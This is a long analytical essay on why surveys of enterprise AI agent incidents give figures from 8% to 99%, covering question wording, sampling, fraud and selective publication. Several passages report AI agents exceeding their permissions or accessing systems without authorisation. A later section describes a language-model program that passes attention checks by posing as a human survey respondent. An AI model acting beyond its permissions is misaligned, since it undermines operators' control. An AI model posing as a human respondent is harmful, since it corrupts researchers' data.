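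In June 2026, VentureBeat surveyed 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. Of these, 18% reported a confirmed AI agent incident. Including near misses tripled the figure to 54%, and the headline describes the whole 54% as enterprises that "have already had an AI agent incident". The sample is small and self-selected, as VentureBeat warns. Even if it were random, sampling error would give the 18% figure a range of about 11% to 25%.

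EMA's figure more than doubles in the same way, from nearly 29% with measurable impact to 65% once near misses are included. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) led with the larger number but labelled it correctly. In the Zenity survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% had had agents exceed their permissions and 47% had had a security incident, so the looser figure was only slightly higher than the stricter one. Its respondents may have regarded nearly every overstep as a security incident, while EMA's stricter figure required measurable impact.

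The survey for Token Security raises the same issue in a more extreme form, because none of the roughly 272 people who reported an incident chose "no material impact". If even one in 50 of those incidents had been harmless, the chance of nobody choosing that answer would be below 1%. In EMA's survey, by contrast, more than half of the organisations with an out-of-scope agent had only a near miss. The published figures fit two explanations. Token's respondents may have used the word "incident" only for events that did damage, which would make the 65% more alarming than it looks. Or the list of impacts may have been so broad that everyone found something to choose, which would make it less alarming.

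The ladder is a simplification because an event that counts under a strict definition doesn't always count under a looser one. A recruitment tool that rejects qualified women causes harm under the OECD's definition, because it violates their rights, but few security managers would record it as a security incident. A survey of security incidents can therefore miss harms that a survey of AI incidents would include.

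Some surveys do not fit the ladder. Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% of the organisations in AvePoint's survey of 750 IT leaders had an agent-related security "breach" in the past 12 months. A breach normally means that someone got in or data got out, so one would expect a figure closer to VentureBeat's 18%. But AvePoint's own chief risk officer used the word "incident" for what appears to be the same finding, so respondents may have seen that looser word. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), based on research supported by the data-security company Rubrik, gives 98% for a "disruptive agent-related incident". Differences in who answered may explain part of the mismatch, but a strict-sounding word in a press release is poor evidence that respondents applied a strict test.

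DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey of 900 respondents by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. It reports that 52% had an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year and 58% had to revoke an agent's access during a live security incident. Oddly, more organisations reported cutting off an agent during an incident than reported an agent-related incident. The second question may have had no time limit, or some respondents may have cut off an agent as a precaution during an attack that didn't involve it. An earlier Gravitee survey also counted suspected incidents and produced a figure of 88%.

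### How McKinsey got 8% and EY got 99%

The two ends of the range both come from consultancies, and the details of their questions matter more than their interests.

In December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people at about 500 organisations who had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Of these, 8% reported an AI incident, 87% reported none and 5% did not know. The previous year's figures were 8%, 89% and 3%. Even if everyone who did not know had been at an organisation with an incident, the latest figure would be only 13%.

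The OECD definition is broader than its place in the table suggests. It covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, breaches of laws that protect those rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A chatbot that leaked customers' medical details would very likely count. Neither Stanford HAI nor McKinsey includes the wording of the survey question or states that respondents saw this definition. Stanford HAI quotes it in a footnote to the chart showing the 8% figure, but the footnote refers to a different chart, on how well organisations responded to their incidents. McKinsey mentions only "AI-related incidents", without defining them.

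Whether respondents saw the definition could change their answers a lot. A compliance officer who saw it might remember a privacy complaint about a chatbot, while one who saw only the phrase "AI incident" might think only of failures that make the news. McKinsey could easily have cleared this up, as it does elsewhere. Tinkoff and colleagues print a question from McKinsey's survey on AI use that defines AI agents in the question itself.

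The small number of affected organisations also limits what anyone can conclude from the follow-up questions. Stanford HAI reports that half of these organisations had three to five incidents, up from 30% a year earlier. But 8% of 500 is about 40 organisations, so the standard error on the 50% figure is about eight percentage points.

McKinsey has another, much higher figure. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The state of AI in 2025* that 51% of respondents whose organisations use AI had seen at least one negative consequence from it. The survey's 1,993 participants answered in June and July 2025. IT Brief UK reports that the question covered the past year and that inaccuracy was the most common consequence.

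The same company, with the same commercial interests, published 8% and 51% for questions that a casual reader might think were the same. The samples differ, and people in charge of AI risk may be slower to admit failures than their colleagues, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, that is a negative consequence, but hardly anyone would call it an incident.

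EY's question was even looser. It surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and 99% reported financial losses from "AI-related risks". The most common risks were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), negative effects on sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*, which covers the 100 British companies in the survey, also lists inaccurate or poor-quality training data (53%) among the common risks. Such a broad definition could include problems that a security team couldn't have prevented, such as a missed carbon target because AI systems used too much electricity.

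EY also seems to have set no minimum for the size of a loss. It estimates the average loss at $4.4 million, which is at most 0.44% of annual revenue for companies this large. About a third of the companies lost $1 million or less. A big company that has used any new technology for a year has probably lost some money on it, so if any loss counts, the 99% figure is believable but not very informative.

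McKinsey and EY both sell advice on AI, so commercial interest alone can't explain why McKinsey found 8% and EY found 99%. Interest can still matter, because a company that wants a high figure can get one honestly by choosing a broad definition. But a company may not need a high figure, since McKinsey reached much the same conclusion from 8% as EY did from 99%. McKinsey stressed that confidence in handling incidents had fallen and that companies should assign clear responsibility for AI, while EY urged them to adopt more controls.

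### Agreement, preambles and "don't know"

Definitions cause the most variation, but question wording matters too. Researchers measure its effect with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. The classic experiments asked about political opinions, which people can be quite unsure of, so wording probably has a smaller effect on questions about events at work.

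Question wording can move a figure through agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In an experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever version they got. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals.

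Economist Enterprise reports that 90% of leaders believe their organisations are rolling out agents too quickly for security staff to assess and control. Respondents seem to have been asked to agree or disagree with a statement to that effect. If so, it would have been fairer to ask whether evaluation is ahead of deployment, level with it or behind, and the figure would probably have been lower.

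Preambles can lead respondents by raising one consideration just before they answer. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, found in January 2003 that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 25 points lower, at 43%, when the question added the true and relevant point that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A questionnaire that opens with a paragraph on how agents leak data, and then asks whether the respondent has had an incident, could have a similar though weaker effect. Respondents would not invent an event, but they might decide that an odd one counted as an incident. A preamble that only defines the terms can improve a question.

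Leaving out a "don't know" option pushes people who have no opinion into one of the other answers. Schuman and Presser asked whether Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. When the question didn't mention having no opinion, 15% said they didn't know and 50% agreed. When it did, 38% had no opinion and 39% agreed. Among people who gave an opinion, however, 59% agreed in the first version and 63% in the second. The option mainly changed the percentage of all respondents who agreed, so readers of a survey need to know whether its percentages include people with no opinion.

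Incident questions may work differently, because respondents who do not know whether an incident occurred will not necessarily guess yes or no in the same proportions as those who do know. Some will say no because they have heard of nothing, and others will say yes because they assume something must have happened. Both groups should be large. DIGIT reports that only one in eight organisations in Gravitee's survey can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier, so the 5% who chose "unknown" in the McKinsey survey looks low.

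Survey producers can find many of these problems cheaply by asking a few people from the target group, before the survey starts, to explain how they understand each question. Academic researchers often skip this step too, even though they have no product to sell. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used surveys of the public about AI, and 38 of them had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

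### Checklists and "at least one"

A survey can show respondents a list of things that might have gone wrong, instead of asking a single question about incidents, and report the share who tick at least one. Lists are useful because they remind people of things they would not have thought of, as the European question about eight AI technologies may do. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to come up with an answer themselves.

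Question layout can also change the figure. In experiments, Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and colleagues (2006) found that respondents endorsed more items when they answered yes or no to each one than when they ticked all that applied. Respondents also took longer with the yes-or-no format, which suggests that they thought harder, although agreement bias could also produce some of the extra yeses.

The more kinds of incident a survey lists, the more chances respondents have to report one by mistake. Suppose a survey lists ten kinds, none of which happened to anyone during the period it covers, and each respondent has a 5% chance of wrongly ticking each item because they misread it, remember an event from two years ago or click carelessly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten items right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of respondents will report at least one incident.

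If each of k items has a false-positive rate of q, the share of respondents with at least one false report is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Items on the list | 1% wrong ticks per item | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same careless 5% of people wrongly ticked every item, the share with at least one false report would stay at 5%, however long the list. If the mistakes never overlapped, it would be 50% for ten items. The share in real surveys is probably somewhere in between, since some people are more careless than others. The 5% is also a guess, but a plausible one, since the American bladder interview gave false positives for 9% of people without the condition in its trial.

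False reports distort the figure most when real incidents are rare. Suppose a survey lists ten incidents, each of which really happened to 1% of organisations, independently, and every affected respondent reports it. About 10% of organisations would then have had at least one. If 5% of the unaffected respondents also ticked each item by mistake, the survey figure would be about 46%, even though no one had lied and the sponsor had not altered the data.

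EY does not explain in its release how its list of risks relates to its 99% figure. If a company counted as soon as it reported any risk on the list, the high figure would be easy to reach. If the three most common risks, at 57%, 55% and 53%, were independent, 91% of companies would have reported at least one of them. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a company with one problem is more likely to have others, but a few more items on the list could bring the total to 99%.

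When a survey publishes results for each item, a reader can avoid much of the error that comes from combining them by looking at the most common one. In SailPoint's survey, 80% of companies reported some unintended action by an agent, while 39% reported the most common one, accessing systems without authorisation. The 39% figure includes mistaken answers to only one item, though it could still be wrong, and the true share of companies with any unintended action could be higher.

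## Who answers, and what they can know

Even a well-worded question can produce very different figures, depending on who answers it and how much they know. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three careful surveys of AI use from late 2025. Their headline results are 18%, 41% and 78%.

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
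|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Census Bureau | Academic economists | Atlanta Fed |
| Who answers | Firms | Individuals | Business executives |
| Responses | About 20,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| What counts | AI in any business function | Generative AI used for one's job | Any of seven kinds of AI |
| Result | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | 78% of workers have an employer that uses AI |

Counting by employee gives a much higher figure for AI use than counting by firm, because large firms employ most workers and the largest firms use AI the most. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and provide 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Suppose 99 firms have ten employees each, one firm has 1,000, and only the big one uses AI. Then 1% of firms use AI, but about half of workers have an employer that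 does, and both figures are correct.

Allen thinks these differences in sample and unit are the most likely main reason for the spread. They probably don't explain all of it. Counting each firm in the Atlanta Fed's sample once, instead of weighting by employees, lowers the 78% only to 69%, because only 38% of the sampled firms are small, compared with 95% in the economy. If 85% of the larger firms in the sample used AI, then 44% of the small ones did, and a sample with the real mix of firm sizes would have given about 46%, still far above 18%. The Atlanta Fed also showed executives a list of technologies, and this may explain much of the remaining gap, as it may in the European survey.

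Most sponsored surveys of AI incidents count respondents without weighting by firm or employee. A bank with 300 security staff has many more chances of appearing in the sample than a plumbing company with none, so the result is probably closer to an employee-weighted figure than a firm-weighted one. Large firms also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. If each AI agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others, a firm with five agents has a 5% chance of at least one incident, compared with 87% for a firm with 200.

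Some surveys deliberately exclude small firms. VentureBeat surveyed only organisations with more than 100 employees, which make up about 2.4% of American firms and employ two thirds of the workforce. EY surveyed only companies with over $1 billion in revenue. A large company comparing itself with its peers may want such a sample, but the results don't describe businesses in general.

### Getting into a business survey

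In a typical commercial survey of businesses, a panel company emails its members a link. The first few questions check whether the member has the right job and works at a large enough company, and often whether that company already uses AI. Only those who pass can continue and earn the reward for finishing, and the survey closes when it has enough responses.

Screening for AI use raises the figure because it excludes firms without AI from the base, which is fine if the sponsor describes the base correctly.

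Screening for job title is riskier because the people who qualify are rare. Imagine a panel of 100,000 people that includes 1,000 real security managers. If 5% of the others claim to be security managers to earn the reward, 4,950 impostors will pass the screen, and only 17% of those who pass will be genuine. A panel company that has checked its members' employers can achieve a much higher share. But when a columnist in Quirk's, a market research magazine, asked people who had left the panel business what share of 100 "B2B decision makers" bought from a panel would be real, most said 10% or 20%. Their answers are only anecdotal, and people who have left an industry may be biased against it, but they suggest that the example is plausible.

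Fraud can also occur inside the organisation that fields the survey. According to an indictment described by the U.S. Department of Justice, senior leaders of the survey company Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They and others allegedly paid people known as "ants" a small fee to pose as ordinary panel members. The department's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* puts the value of the scheme at $10 million. The scheme lasted until 2023, and some of the buyers were careful. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) describes a psychologist at Northwestern University who learned of the indictment just after using Op4G for a federally funded project.

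Even a reputable polling company and a diligent client can get a bad sample. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a survey it had commissioned from YouGov, which found that 12% of people in England and Wales attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points, which could account for most of the four-point rise. YouGov had not properly applied some of its own fraud checks. The Bible Society had delayed publication for three months to question the data, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, but as a client it could not inspect those checks.

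YouGov, discussing young people from ethnic minorities, explained that fraud does more damage in surveys of hard-to-reach groups because fewer genuine respondents are available. Security executives at companies with AI agents must be even harder to find.

### Non-response

Most people who are invited to take a survey ignore it, which skews the results if those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms had an AI incident, and that 30% of those firms answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. The survey gets 60 answers from firms with an incident and 80 from firms without, so it reports a prevalence of 43% instead of the true 20%, even if every answer is truthful. Inviting 100,000 firms at the same response rates would not reduce the error.

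If the true prevalence is p and affected firms are k times as likely to answer as unaffected firms, the prevalence among respondents will be kp / (kp + 1 − p).

| True prevalence | Affected firms a third as likely to answer | Three times as likely | Five times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 14% | 21% |
| 20% | 8% | 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 83% |

When the condition is rare, the survey's estimate is about k times the true figure. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley suspected this error in a 2007 survey of phishing victims by the research firm Gartner. Gartner's estimate was ten times as high as estimates that did not rely on surveys.

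For AI incidents, k could be above or below 1. A security manager who has dealt with an incident caused by an AI agent may be more inclined to answer a survey on agent security, but the company's lawyers may have told them not to discuss the incident with anyone.

The formula also shows which gaps non-response could plausibly explain. If the true figure were McKinsey's 8%, affected people would have to be about ten times as likely as others to answer for a survey to report Zenity's 47%, which seems too large a difference. Non-response could more easily explain the gap between the two April surveys. If k was only about twice as high for the Token survey as for the Zenity survey, the same population would give 65% in the Token survey and 47% in the Zenity survey.

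Readers usually can't judge k, since few sponsored surveys report even a response rate. The columnist in Quirk's says companies can struggle to get 2% of their own business customers to answer. A low rate doesn't by itself discredit a survey. The Census Bureau gets answers from only about one in ten of the firms it contacts, but it knows which firms it asked, so it can compare those that answered with those that didn't. Someone who posts an open link can't make that comparison, because they have no list of who was asked.

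### Careless, bogus and artificial respondents

Some people who do answer click through as fast as they can to get the reward, without trying to tell the truth.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, written for the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) measured how common such respondents are. In November 2024 Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in source and included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

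These respondents tend to say yes and to pick options near the top of a list, which is harder to correct for than random answering. When Pew randomised the order of the answers to 13 questions, moving an option to the top raised its share by an average of seven points. Sponsors mostly ask about incidents with a yes-or-no question or a checklist, so both habits would raise the figure.

Bogus respondents can greatly inflate the measured share of people who hold a rare attitude. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew put the same question, in the same words, to a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, 3% of that age group agreed. If about 18% of the supposed under-30s in the first poll were bogus respondents who agreed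 with everything, that alone would produce the difference.

Screening respondents helps, but not enough. When Mercer removed everyone who failed a trap question, the share of respondents who said yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions fell from 7% to 1%, but the average effect of answer order fell only from seven points to three. A commercial screening service did about as well, although it flagged nearly half the sample. Matching respondents to a voter register made the data worse, largely because many honest people had declined to give their names.

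Cleaning the data can make a figure less accurate. Before screening, the Pew sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 election. All three screening methods put Harris ahead by three to seven points, though Trump had won. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus respondents had offset this because they tend to claim that they voted for the winner.

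Pew sampled the general public, so the 18% can't be applied directly to surveys of IT managers. The share in those surveys could be lower if the panel company verifies employers, or higher if better pay attracts more impostors.

AI adds another kind of false respondent. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to take surveys. The program receives an age, education, income and home state, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types one letter at a time with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

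That experiment shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a survey when someone supplies the link is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over months. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Their distinction is still sound, but it is less reassuring for surveys that recruit through an open web page, as the Cloud Security Alliance has done, because there are no account histories to check.

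Newer studies have tried to measure how often AI answers online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that humans passed and most agents failed. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably containing AI text, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The two studies used different tests, but both found large differences between suppliers, and few sponsors of AI surveys name the supplier they used.

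One agent in the Zhang study escaped detection every time. Its designer knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. It could make a profit on a survey that pays executives $50. For now, human cheats may be the larger problem, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* argues. It describes social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys.

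### Why surveys overcount rare events

Honest mistakes can also distort a survey's results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 firms had an AI incident last year, and that respondents at 45 of them report it. If 10% of respondents at the other 950 firms wrongly report one, that adds 95 false reports. The survey's estimate of prevalence will be 14% when the true figure is 5%, and about two thirds of the firms counted as affected will have had no incident.

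In this example, 10% of true cases go unreported and 10% of unaffected firms are false positives. The false positives far outnumber the missed cases because there are 19 times as many unaffected firms as affected ones. With these error rates, the mistakes balance only when the true prevalence is 50%. The survey overcounts below that and undercounts above it, so a true 80% would come out as 74%. The errors also make changes look smaller. If the true prevalence doubled from 5% to 10%, the survey figure would rise only from 14% to 18%.

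Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the damage. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. If r is the share of respondents who report the condition, s is the share of true cases who report it, and f is the false-positive rate, the true prevalence is:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The same formula turned the 16.5% from the American bladder survey into 14.4%.

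Some of the inputs to the correction are known for the study by Zhang and colleagues. Their five tests flagged all the commercial AI agents that had simple instructions, but also 2.4% of the people they tested in person. The correction lowers the share flagged on Mechanical Turk from 41% to about 40%, and on Prolific from 6% to under 4%. This assumes that people at home fail the tests no more often than people with a researcher watching, and that few agents pass.

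For AI incidents, nobody normally knows s or f, and when the reported figure is low, a small error in f can greatly change the estimated prevalence. If 14% report an incident and s is 90%, a false-positive rate (f) of 5% implies a true prevalence of about 11%, while a rate of 13% implies about 1%. Measuring s and f would require log inspections that few companies would allow. Rates from another survey are a poor substitute because they depend on that survey's wording, definition of an incident and respondents.

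The formula can still rule out some explanations. McKinsey's survey can't have had a false-positive rate of 10%, because at least 10% of respondents would then have reported an incident even if none had occurred, and only 8% did. False positives alone can hardly explain the high figures either. If the true prevalence were 8% and s were 90%, about 43% of unaffected respondents would have to report an incident wrongly to produce Zenity's 47%. Carelessness on the scale that Pew found would not produce that many errors. A sample full of impostors might, but it is more likely that respondents applied a loose definition of "incident", which is not a mistake on their part.

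### Incidents that nobody noticed or will admit

The example assumed that 90% of affected firms report their incidents, which is probably too high, because respondents can only report incidents they know about. Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census survey did not know whether their firm used AI. Knowing whether an AI system did something wrong in the past year is surely harder, which is another reason to doubt the 5% "unknown" in McKinsey's survey.

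AI incidents are easy to miss. If an agent works through an employee's account and copies a customer list, the logs may show only that the employee copied it. Most respondents to the Aembit survey could not clearly tell an agent's actions from an employee's. Some employees also use AI tools without telling the IT department, which then has no reason to monitor those tools. In a large company, the person filling in the survey may never have heard about an incident in another country or division.

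Other respondents know about an incident but don't report it. They may doubt that the survey is anonymous, particularly if they gave a work email address to enter a prize draw, or the incident may have been their own fault.

Suppose firms notice half of their incidents and respondents admit to 80% of those, so that s is 40%. With a true prevalence of 30% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the survey result would be 13%, less than half the true figure. A low figure like McKinsey's 8% is therefore not necessarily the safe one to quote, even though it comes from a question that sounds stricter.

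Differences in detection also distort comparisons between firms. A company that installs monitoring software will find incidents it used to miss, and will then look worse in a survey than a company that monitors nothing. If a vendor of such software surveys its own customers, it may get a high incident rate that is accurate for those customers. The rate among other firms could be even higher without their staff knowing.

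### How one answer can dominate an average loss

In a survey of 1,000 people, one liar can change a percentage by at most a tenth of a point, but can change an average amount of money without limit, because respondents can type any number.

Florêncio and Herley calculated that if a cybercrime survey uses 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One false claim of $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft reached about 5,000 people. Analysts threw out two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

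Such errors do not cancel out. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by millions. Honest answers can also produce an unreliable average, because a few victims bear most of the losses. If 2% of 1,000 respondents were victims, the average depends on 20 people. If losses are spread as unevenly as American household wealth, about half of the total will come from one of those 20, so a different 20 victims could give a very different average.

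Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean with the median, the amount that half the victims exceed. A mean far above the median is a sign that a few large answers dominate. In the Gartner phishing survey, the mean was $857 and the median $200, a ratio of 4.3. Under the statistical model they use, that ratio implies 1% of victims account for 59% of losses. They advise readers to discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration.

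The best-known average for AI losses is EY's $4.4 million, from 975 large companies. EY reported that about a third of them lost $1 million or less, so the median must be above $1 million and the ratio of mean to median below 4.4. This is consistent with a fairly even spread of losses or with one as extreme as Gartner's. In the extreme case, about ten companies would account for well over half of the total. A single typing error could affect the average as much. If one executive had entered $4 billion instead of $4 million, and nobody caught it, the average would have risen by about $4.1 million, nearly doubling. EY may have screened for such entries. It may also have asked respondents to choose a range, in which case the average would depend on the value its analysts gave to the top range.

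A single large loss shifts the average more in a smaller group. Infosecurity Magazine gave £2.9 million as the average loss for the 100 British companies in the same survey, and one company that lost £100 million would account for £1 million of that average. The executives are also estimating losses that few accounting systems record. A regulatory fine has an exact amount, but the cost of biased outputs or a missed sustainability target is largely a guess, and an executive at a company with billions in revenue can guess $10 million as easily as $1 million.

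## What is published and how it becomes a headline

A survey can mislead even if its questions are clear and its respondents are genuine and all answer correctly, because someone still decides which results to publish and how to describe them. A sponsor who wants a stronger story can release results selectively by withholding a whole survey, leaving out some questions, or leading with whichever subgroup or cut-off gives the largest figure. A sponsor, or a journalist with no connection to the sponsor, can also restate a result more strongly than the data allow.

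| What happens | Can a reader detect it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor withholds a whole survey | Almost never | A public register of surveys |
| A sponsor withholds some questions | Sometimes | The full questionnaire |
| A sponsor leads with the highest subgroup or cut-off | Often | Results for every group and every answer |
| Someone restates a result too strongly | Usually | The original figure and its wording |

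Readers can't tell from a press release whether a vendor paid for only one survey or paid for three and released one. Withheld questions are easier to find. CSA recruits respondents through open web pages, so anyone who saved a questionnaire can check whether the report covers all of its 29 or so questions. Most sponsors don't make this check possible.

Missing answers are even easier to spot, because the percentages should add up to 100. In its release on the Zenity survey, the Cloud Security Alliance said that only 15% of respondents had a defined owner for 76–100% of their AI agents, and that 34% had one for 26–50%. The release omits the answers of the other 51%. If they all chose 51–75%, about two thirds of respondents have owners for most of their agents. If they all chose the lowest band, the situation is much worse than the release suggests. The full report may well include these answers,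 but a journalist who worked only from the release wouldn't have them.

### How selection raises a figure when every answer is true

An analyst can calculate several defensible figures from one set of survey answers about AI incidents. The analyst could count incidents from the past year or from any time, and only confirmed incidents or suspected ones too. They could also include or exclude firms without agents, and include or exclude people who answered "don't know". Together, these four choices produce 16 defensible versions of the figure.

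Suppose a sponsor can choose among ten defensible versions of a figure, which vary independently around the truth in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each version has a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points above the truth, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The highest version is therefore more than 15 points too high about half the time, and on average it is 15.4 points too high. If the true figure is 40%, a sponsor who always publishes the highest version will publish about 55% on average, even though nobody has given or recorded a false answer.

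| Versions to choose from | Average excess of the highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 20 | 18.7 points |

Choosing the higher of just two versions adds more than five points, so a sponsor doesn't need to search the data for long. The margin of error doesn't include this increase. The Zenity survey's standard error is 2.4 points, and surveying more people would reduce that but not the 15 points.

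Assuming that the versions are independent overstates the excess, because they all come from the same respondents and share some errors. If half of the variance is common to all ten versions, the average excess falls to about 11 points. But a standard deviation of 10 points may be too low for surveys of AI incidents. Adding near misses raised the figure by 36 points in both the VentureBeat survey and the one for Cequence, although incidents and near misses are arguably different things, not two measurements of the same thing.

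The same inflation can occur when sponsors withhold nothing. If ten vendors each publish an honest survey in full and journalists cover only the most alarming one, the figure the public sees will be too high by the same 15 points on average.

### Why silence should give a sponsor away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that selective release shouldn't work. Suppose everyone knows that a security vendor has surveyed its market and wants people to believe incidents are common. Any result from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the vendor stays silent, readers might at first guess 50%. But a vendor with a result above 50% would do better to publish it, so readers should infer from silence that the result is below 50%, or 25% on average. A vendor with a result of 30% would then want to publish too, which lowers readers' guess further.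 The process continues until vendors publish every result above zero and readers take silence to mean that the survey found nothing.

This requires readers to know that the survey exists, to know whether the sponsor wants a high or low figure, and to be suitably suspicious when no results are published. It also requires that publishing costs almost nothing and that sponsors can't lie about the results they publish. Some of these assumptions are reasonable for AI surveys. A press release is cheap compared with fieldwork, and anyone can guess that a security vendor prefers a high incident figure. Sponsors probably seldom invent figures, although some describe them very loosely.

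The premise that readers know about the survey usually fails. Suppose that only half of vendors have run a survey, and readers can't tell which ones. A silent vendor might have a low result, or it might have no result at all. Let t be the result at which a vendor gains nothing by publishing, because readers would assume the same figure if it stayed silent. Silent vendors include the half without a survey, for whom the best guess is 50%, and those with results below t, which average t/2. So:

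t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = 0.41. Vendors with results below 41% can therefore stay silent, and even perfectly rational readers will not hold it against them. The published surveys will average 71%, while all the surveys average 50%, so someone who averages the published figures will get an estimate 21 points too high.

Readers can't tell that a report has left out a result if they don't know the question was asked. For example, if a questionnaire asked whether an incident cost any money and the report omits the answers, only someone who has seen the questionnaire can ask why.

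*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender who can omit data from a reader who doesn't know how much data the sender had. The sender's best strategy is roughly to choose a somewhat inflated claim and then release a large body of data that looks as it would if the claim were true. A selective sponsor would therefore publish a long report in which many findings point the same way, rather than a single shocking number, so a report's length is poor evidence that its sponsor held nothing back. More data helps the sender persuade readers even when the extra data would teach them nothing. The paper also notes that there is little empirical work on how what people disclose relates to the evidence they have, so it is unclear how closely real sponsors follow this strategy.

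Readers who know how much selection took place can correct for it, and may even learn more than they would from unselected data. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random data with the highest results from a larger batch, and finds that the selected data are more informative when the errors follow a normal curve. Among the ten versions of a survey figure, for example, the highest has a standard deviation of only 5.9 points, compared with 10 for a version picked at random. A reader who knows that the sponsor chose the highest can subtract 15.4 points and get a better estimate than a random pick would give. With some patterns of error in which very large errors are more common, selection makes the reader worse off.

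In practice, readers don't know how many versions there were. If they think it equally likely that there was one version or ten, the best they can do is subtract 7.7 points, which gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 11 points, slightly more than with a randomly picked version. In the 2018 version of the paper, the economists found that this kind of uncertainty tends to hurt the reader, though selected data can still be better than random data. They also found that selection can help even a reader who doesn't suspect it, if that reader starts out strongly inclined to reject the claim. For example, a board that would dismiss all but overwhelming evidence of a real risk might make a better decision if the evidence were inflated than if it were honest.

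They also found that a sponsor can lose by being selective. In one case, readers know how much selection to expect and discount the result by exactly the right amount, so the sponsor pays to collect extra data and gains nothing. Such a sponsor would do better to commit to publishing everything, which it could do by registering the survey and its questions before fieldwork, as drug companies do with trials.

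### Zenity's nine in ten

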